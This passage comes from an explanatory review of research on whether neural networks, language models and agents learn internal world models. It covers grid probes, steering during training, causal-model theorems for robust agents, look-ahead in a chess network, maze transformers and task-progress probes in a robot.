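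Lepori and colleagues also measured the energy of the words when they recurred in the examples, and found that the words matched the grid less well there than in the walk. They take this as evidence that the models did not carry the grid over to the new task. The blog post's explanation would also predict this result, since a word in the examples doesn't come directly after one of its neighbours.

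### Solved puzzles from other grids

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) added up to 32 solved puzzles, each with its own walk and a different arrangement of words, before the puzzle the model had to solve. This raised accuracy on the two-step rule in three Qwen3 models on all five grid shapes they tried, but it did not improve the models' representations of the grid. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe on a middle layer ranked a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of non-neighbours 78% of the time without solved puzzles and 76% of the time with 16.

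To test whether solved puzzles in the prompt made the models use the grid more, the researchers removed the directions that the probe relied on and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. They tested three models on five shapes, for 15 cases in total. Without solved puzzles, removing the grid directions did more damage than removing random ones in only one case. With 16 solved puzzles, it did more damage in nine. Adding the puzzles increased the damage from removing the grid directions, relative to random removal, in all 15 cases, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

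Matsutani and colleagues describe this as greater but still partial use of the grid, but their results table supports a weaker reading. The damage from removing the grid rose in only eight cases, while the damage from random removal fell in all 15. Much of the change therefore comes from the models becoming less sensitive to random removal, whose effect the researchers subtract as a baseline.

The solved puzzles also teach models to eliminate words. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final puzzle, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. The researchers accept that elimination accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it, because models that chose one of the three remaining words were right more often than the one time in three expected from guessing.

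Shuffling made a clear difference to three newer closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, so they must have used information about which words were neighbours. GPT-6.1-Terra got over 80% right with 32 solved puzzles. The scores don't show whether the information took the form of a grid, and nobody outside the companies can intervene on these models' activations to check.

### Models that write out their steps

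Lepori and colleagues also gave their rule test to four models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. With written coordinates, the two Gemini models scored almost perfectly, so they could learn the rule. The models scored higher when told the grid's size and that the examples mapped one position to another, but they still made mistakes.

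These results don't carry over to current models. Matsutani and colleagues tested newer models, but they turned reasoning off or set it to low and limited replies to 16 tokens, so the scores don't measure what those models could do if allowed to reason at length.

A model that reasons in writing could answer correctly without an internal grid. It could copy each word's neighbours from the prompt and work out the answer from those notes. This is easy on a line, where "math" is two steps from "apple" if "bird" is next to both. On a grid, up to eight words can be two steps from a given word, and the model has to find the one in the right direction. It could do this from its notes, because words two steps apart share one neighbour if they are in a straight line and two if they are on a diagonal. But this takes much more reasoning, which may be why grids were so much harder.

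The evidence is mixed on whether the models rely on written notes or internal representations. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its scores, which is expected if it relied on written notes. Switching reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised its scores substantially, especially for naming the next word on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal representations, which worked better than faulty notes. Researchers could test this directly in an open model that writes out its reasoning, by changing one word in its notes or removing the grid from its activations and seeing which change affects the answer.

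### Facts from the prompt during training

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a simpler task to study how the use of information from a prompt develops as a model trains. They gave models a short list that assigned a task to each of several names, then some distracting words, then a question about one name. They tested Pythia models at snapshots saved during training. In one experiment with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the accuracy of the model's own answers reached only 61%. In the earlier grammar experiments on Pythia, grammatical number became readable before it affected the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested for a similar delay and found none, but their probe already beat guessing at the first snapshot, so they would have missed it if the information had become readable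 earlier.

Ravulapalli and Chadha then tried to correct the model's wrong answers by steering. They pushed the activations away from the task the model had named, towards the correct task, towards the task the probe had decoded, or in a random direction.

| Training step | Wrong answers | Repaired by pushing towards the correct task | Repaired by pushing towards the probe's task | Repaired by a random push |
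|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, the model responded well to a push towards the correct task, so the later gains in the fourth column may come largely from the probe choosing better targets. The saved data don't settle this because they don't record which targets were wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha also caution that successful steering doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

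As in the grammar experiments, a model's scores for the possible answers can still reflect the right answer when the model chooses a wrong one. At the end of training, a decoder given the 1.4-billion-parameter model's final activations did no better on the model's errors than one given only these scores. The comparison used one training run and one wording for the test questions, so it could have missed a difference.

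The researchers don't identify why the models choose wrong answers. They also recorded rising probe accuracy in OLMo-2 models, but they haven't released the code that produced those probes, and they say others can't yet check that result.

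## What adaptation proves about an agent's causal knowledge

In the experiments so far, researchers found a representation in a network and then tested whether the network used it, or whether it carried over to new conditions. Two theorems instead assume that an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach some goal, already copes well with new conditions or new goals. They then show what such an agent must have learned.

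### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. The result holds for any architecture and kind of training.

In this setting, the environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, such as air pressure, a barometer's needle and rain. The agent sees some or none of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the variables. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision based on what the agent sees. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible policy's.

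The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with one that depends at most on the old value. Examples are holding the needle at low and swapping low and high. The agent must have low regret under every such intervention and under every mixture of them, where chance decides which one happens. It knows which mixture applies but can't practise first. Knowing the mixture makes the task easier, so an agent that has to work out the change for itself needs at least the same knowledge.

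The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. This excludes most robots and game players, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. Finally, the theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are. If one choice were always best, an agent could make it without knowing anything about the environment.

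If the agent has no regret, its policy determines the exact causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. Exceptions require finely balanced numbers, as when a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average. If the agent has a little regret, its policy determines an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy after any of these changes.

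### Finding where the choice switches

The proof is a procedure for extracting the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it gains 3 points if it rains and loses 1 point if it doesn't. We want to find p, the probability of rain when someone holds the barometer's needle at "low".

We tell the agent that with probability q, someone will hold the needle at low, and that otherwise a roof will keep the street dry. The agent can't see which of the two has happened. Its average gain from carrying the umbrella is

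q × (3p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.

The umbrella is therefore worth carrying once q exceeds 1/(4p). We raise q from 0 to 1 and note where the agent changes its choice. If it switches at q = 0.5, it must be using p = 0.5, the correct value for the barometer in the first section. An agent that confused making the needle low with seeing it low would use p = 0.74, switch at q = 0.34, and lose points on average for any q between 0.34 and 0.5.

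We can repeat this with other interventions. With the needle held at high, the agent again switches at 0.5, so the needle has no effect on rain. With the pressure held at low, it switches at 0.31, which gives p = 0.8. With the pressure held at high, the umbrella isn't worth carrying even when q is 1, so we replace the roof with a machine that makes rain. The agent then switches at 0.94, which gives p = 0.2. The two values of p differ, so pressure affects rain. The full procedure holds every variable but one fixed, which separates direct causes from indirect ones.

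Regret makes the switching points uncertain. With the needle held at low, the average gain is 2q − 1, so an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 points could switch anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Our estimate of p could therefore be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.56. If the needle had a small effect on rain, we might miss it, so the approximate model can leave out weak causal links.

### What the training data must contain

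The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If an agent can adapt to all these changes, its training data and any assumptions built into the training must together have been enough to identify the causal model. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden within transfer. Records of needle readings and rain don't identify the causal model, so no method can reliably train an agent on those records alone to cope with a taped needle. Data from changed conditions can help. For example, if the needle's readings shift after someone changes the pressure, then pressure affects the needle.

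An agent can also discover causal links by experimenting after training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert who first experimented to find out what caused what and then used the answer. The agents did not act during training, but once they could, they found and used causal links that never occurred in the expert's data.

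Suppose the recordings show an expert trying five levers to see which one opens a gate, and the fifth lever never works. If the gate later needs the fifth lever, a learner that has learned to try every lever will succeed, while one that has memorised which levers work will fail. Lampinen and colleagues also found that language models could apply such strategies when the prompt contained a few examples of experiments with explanations.

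This is consistent with Pearl's point about passive observation, because the recordings contain the expert's interventions and the agent later makes its own. But it affects how to read Richens and Everitt's theorem, because an agent that experiments after a change must have the causal information by the time it decides, but need not have stored it during training.

### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. They prove that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its policy determines such a model.

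The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, which means that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate from the policy, then

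|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. Its goal is to push the door ten times and have it open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. When k is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success. When k is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance. The best robot therefore switches at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives the probability, 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

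Ten pushes correspond to a goal with 21 sub-goals because the robot has to return to the door each time. The table shows the largest error the general bound allows in the estimate for this door.

| Longest goal | No failures beyond the unavoidable (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 sub-goals | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 sub-goals | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 sub-goals | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

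Making goals about four times as long halves the bound on the model's error, so even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception: with 201 sub-goals and no avoidable failures, the bound for an event with a 1% chance is also about 1%, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It will push a door rather than pull it whether the chances of success are 70% and 40% or 90% and 10%, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities.

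Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate given by the bound.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to some environments that the agent can't fully see. This 2026 paper also gives an example where the original conclusion fails because every state looks the same to the agent. The best policy then doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it.

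The same paper points out that the goals in the original proof require an agent to judge which of two events is more likely, not to move around intelligently. The robot makes this kind of judgment when it bets on the number of times the door will open. It could be very good at getting through doors and still be bad at these bets. Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model. That follows for agents that meet their definition, but it is less clear that every agent people would call general has to meet it.

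The 2025 theorem also guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Suppose two variables change in the same step and are correlated. The transition probabilities can be the same whichever one affects the other. An agent can reach all its goals by planning with those probabilities, without knowing which variable is the cause. It would need to know which one is the cause if someone took control of either variable.

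### What behaviour leaves open

Both theorems show that someone could calculate a model from the agent's choices, but not that any part of the agent holds that model in a readable form. In the umbrella example, an agent could store the switching points 0.5, 0.31 and 0.94 in a table and look them up for each choice. We could work out every probability of rain from this table, although two of them, 0.8 and 0.2, don't appear in it. Li and colleagues saw little point in crediting a table of tic-tac-toe moves with a model of the game, and one could say the same of this table.

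Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model because its policy depends on those activations. But their method compares the agent's choices across many goals. While the agent pursues one goal, its activations only have to determine the next action, so a probe might not find the transition probabilities in them. The paper states explicitly that the theorem proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

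Failure to adapt doesn't prove that an agent lacks a causal model either, since the agent might have a good model but plan badly. The network that predicted orbits but not forces may have failed for a similar reason, as discussed earlier.

The conclusion doesn't apply to agents that adapt only within a narrow range. If the only possible change is that someone holds the needle at low, the umbrella agent needs to know only one number, 0.5, and nothing about pressure. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have still learned part of the causal model. Researchers can test a real system on only a sample of the possible changes, so they can't confirm that it meets the theorem's condition.

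### When training favours the right variables

The two theorems describe successful agents but not how training produces them. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, study when a network will recover the hidden variables that generated its data. Many sets of internal variables fit the same data equally well, so the answer must depend on the network's inductive bias. The paper assumes a bias towards simple functions.

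They encode every variable as a string of 1s and −1s, and measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of inputs it multiplies together. In the cold store, let t be 1 when it is warm and −1 when it is cold, and let d be 1 when the door is open and −1 when it is shut. Their product, m = t × d, is 1 when it is warm and the door is open, or when it is cold and the door is shut. A network could represent t and d, or it could represent t and m and recover d as t × m.

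| Task | Degree if the network represents t and d | Degree if the network represents t and m |
|---|---|---|
| Is it warm? | 1 | 1 |
| Is the door open? | 1 | 2 |
| Is m equal to 1? | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

If the three tasks are equally common, neither representation is simpler overall. If the network has to report the temperature and the door more often than m, then t and d are the simpler choice. Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Averaged over all possible tasks, every representation that keeps enough information is equally complex. If the mix of tasks even slightly favors simple functions of the true variables, the simplest solution recovers those variables, except that it may reorder them or swap 1 and −1.

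The variety of tasks also matters, because a shared representation becomes worthwhile only when enough tasks benefit from it. For a single task, computing the answer directly is never more complex than building a representation and then using it.

The proof requires an unlimited number of tasks and a network that always finds the simplest solution. It also needs some tasks whose answer is just one of the hidden variables, although these can be extremely rare and the researchers suspect that the proof would hold without them. The theory doesn't cover causes and effects among the hidden variables, so a network could recover t and d without any information about whether an open door warms the store.

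For some tasks, the theory does predict better transfer. Suppose a network learns a new task only from cases in which few of the hidden variables are −1, and is then tested on all combinations. If it already represents the true variables, its error can be zero. A network that learned the simplest direct solution would do worse than one that always answered 0, halfway between the two possible answers. The theory predicts this advantage only for tasks that the true variables make much simpler.

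The design of the network also affects which functions are simple for it. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects. In half of the MLP units, they replaced the usual activation function with one that either left its input unchanged or squared it, because these operations suit the formulas of motion. The original and modified transformers both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the modified one made smaller errors on objects with new speeds and sizes.

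### Future moves in a chess network

The 2025 theorem does not show whether an agent uses its model to plan. Chess engines usually plan by searching through possible moves, and Leela Chess Zero combines this search with a neural network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The network still plays at a high level without the search.

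The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before choosing the knight's.

They tested this by patching. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the first move's landing square and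 the square they had changed. This averaged only 0.55.

A single attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the one attention weight linking those squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead, which is White's next move, with 92% accuracy where Leela found a single best line.

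Patching alone would not show that h4 carries a planned move, because the activation there might record only that h4 is a useful square for an attack, which a heuristic could detect without looking ahead. The probe and attention head results make look-ahead more likely, because information about the later move reaches the earlier one in time to affect it. But the puzzles are a selective sample. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also used only the standard rules of chess, so they don't test whether Leela's look-ahead would adapt if, for example, knights moved differently.

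### Mazes and simulated games

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test of transfer. The study used sparse autoencoders to find features that represent the maze inside maze-solving transformers. "Causal" in the title refers to the features' role inside the network. The researchers confirmed that role by switching features on or off and observing the networks' behaviour, although activating a feature was easier than suppressing one.

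The researchers then activated more features at once than the networks had encountered in training, so that the features represented mazes with more connections. The networks could still reason about these mazes, but they failed when the researchers described the same mazes in the input instead.

This suggests that the networks are limited in building the map from the input, not in using it. It supports the concern about Othello-GPT that editing a board bypasses the step in which the network works it out. However, a maze with more connections may also have a longer description than any in training, so the networks could have failed because of the input's length rather than the maze itself.

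Some networks are trained explicitly as world models. IRIS and DIAMOND simulate Atari games by predicting what happens after each action, so that another network can practise in the simulation. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang used linear probes to recover the positions of objects and the score from versions trained on Breakout and Pong. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions produced correlated changes in the predictions.

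This is evidence that the simulators use the represented positions. A stronger test would check whether the predicted frame matches the new position and compare the effect of the shift with that of a random shift. Correct predictions from edited positions would still not show whether the simulator could handle a change in the game itself, such as a ball that bounces off the paddle at a different angle.

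### Task progress in a robot

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims about a robot's internal representations. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on new inputs like those it trained on. It is strongly decodable if the probe still gives the right value, without retraining, after researchers change the inputs that the property depends on. It is steerable if shifting the activations along the probe's direction makes the robot act as if the property had changed.

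For example, suppose a probe predicts the height of the object that a robot has been told to pick up. If the object was always a red mug in the probe's training data, the probe may output the mug's height. The height would then be weakly decodable. To test for strong decodability, researchers could change the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" and check whether the probe outputs the bowl's height.

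The study's robot model, π0.5, chooses movements based on camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction. The researchers probed it for task progress, defined as the share of time remaining before the robot finishes. A linear probe on the first layer predicted this with an R² of 0.95. But when they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the probe's predictions hardly changed. The probe seems to have relied on the images alone, so task progress failed the test for strong decodability.

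They then trained a new probe on a later layer, with examples of swapped instructions that they labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, though its R² on ordinary inputs fell to 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but their definition requires a probe to follow the change without training on it. The new probe could also succeed by detecting that the instruction didn't match what the robot was doing, without measuring progress on the new task.

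To test steerability, the researchers shifted the first layer's activations so that the probe there measured 20% more progress. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's selected movements were not close to those from the later point in the demonstration. The researchers concluded that progress is not steerable.

That conclusion applies only to the one direction and layer tested, as with the null results in the grammar experiments. The target was also demanding. While a robot arm is still reaching for a pear, its cameras show that it isn't holding the pear, so it shouldn't make the movement for lowering it onto a plate even if its estimate of progress is wrong. If the robot used progress only to decide when to stop, this experiment would probably not detect that use.

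The progress probe transferred to tasks outside its training data, but this is transfer by the probe, not by the robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the probe to detect when the robot is failing. Their detector compares the probe's estimate of the time remaining with how long the task normally takes, and raises a warning if the robot falls too far behind. When they added noise, blur and colour changes to the images, it performed about as well as detectors that need labelled examples of failure. The probe is useful here because the robot's policy does not always adapt to such changes, and when it fails, the lack of progress is still visible in its activations.
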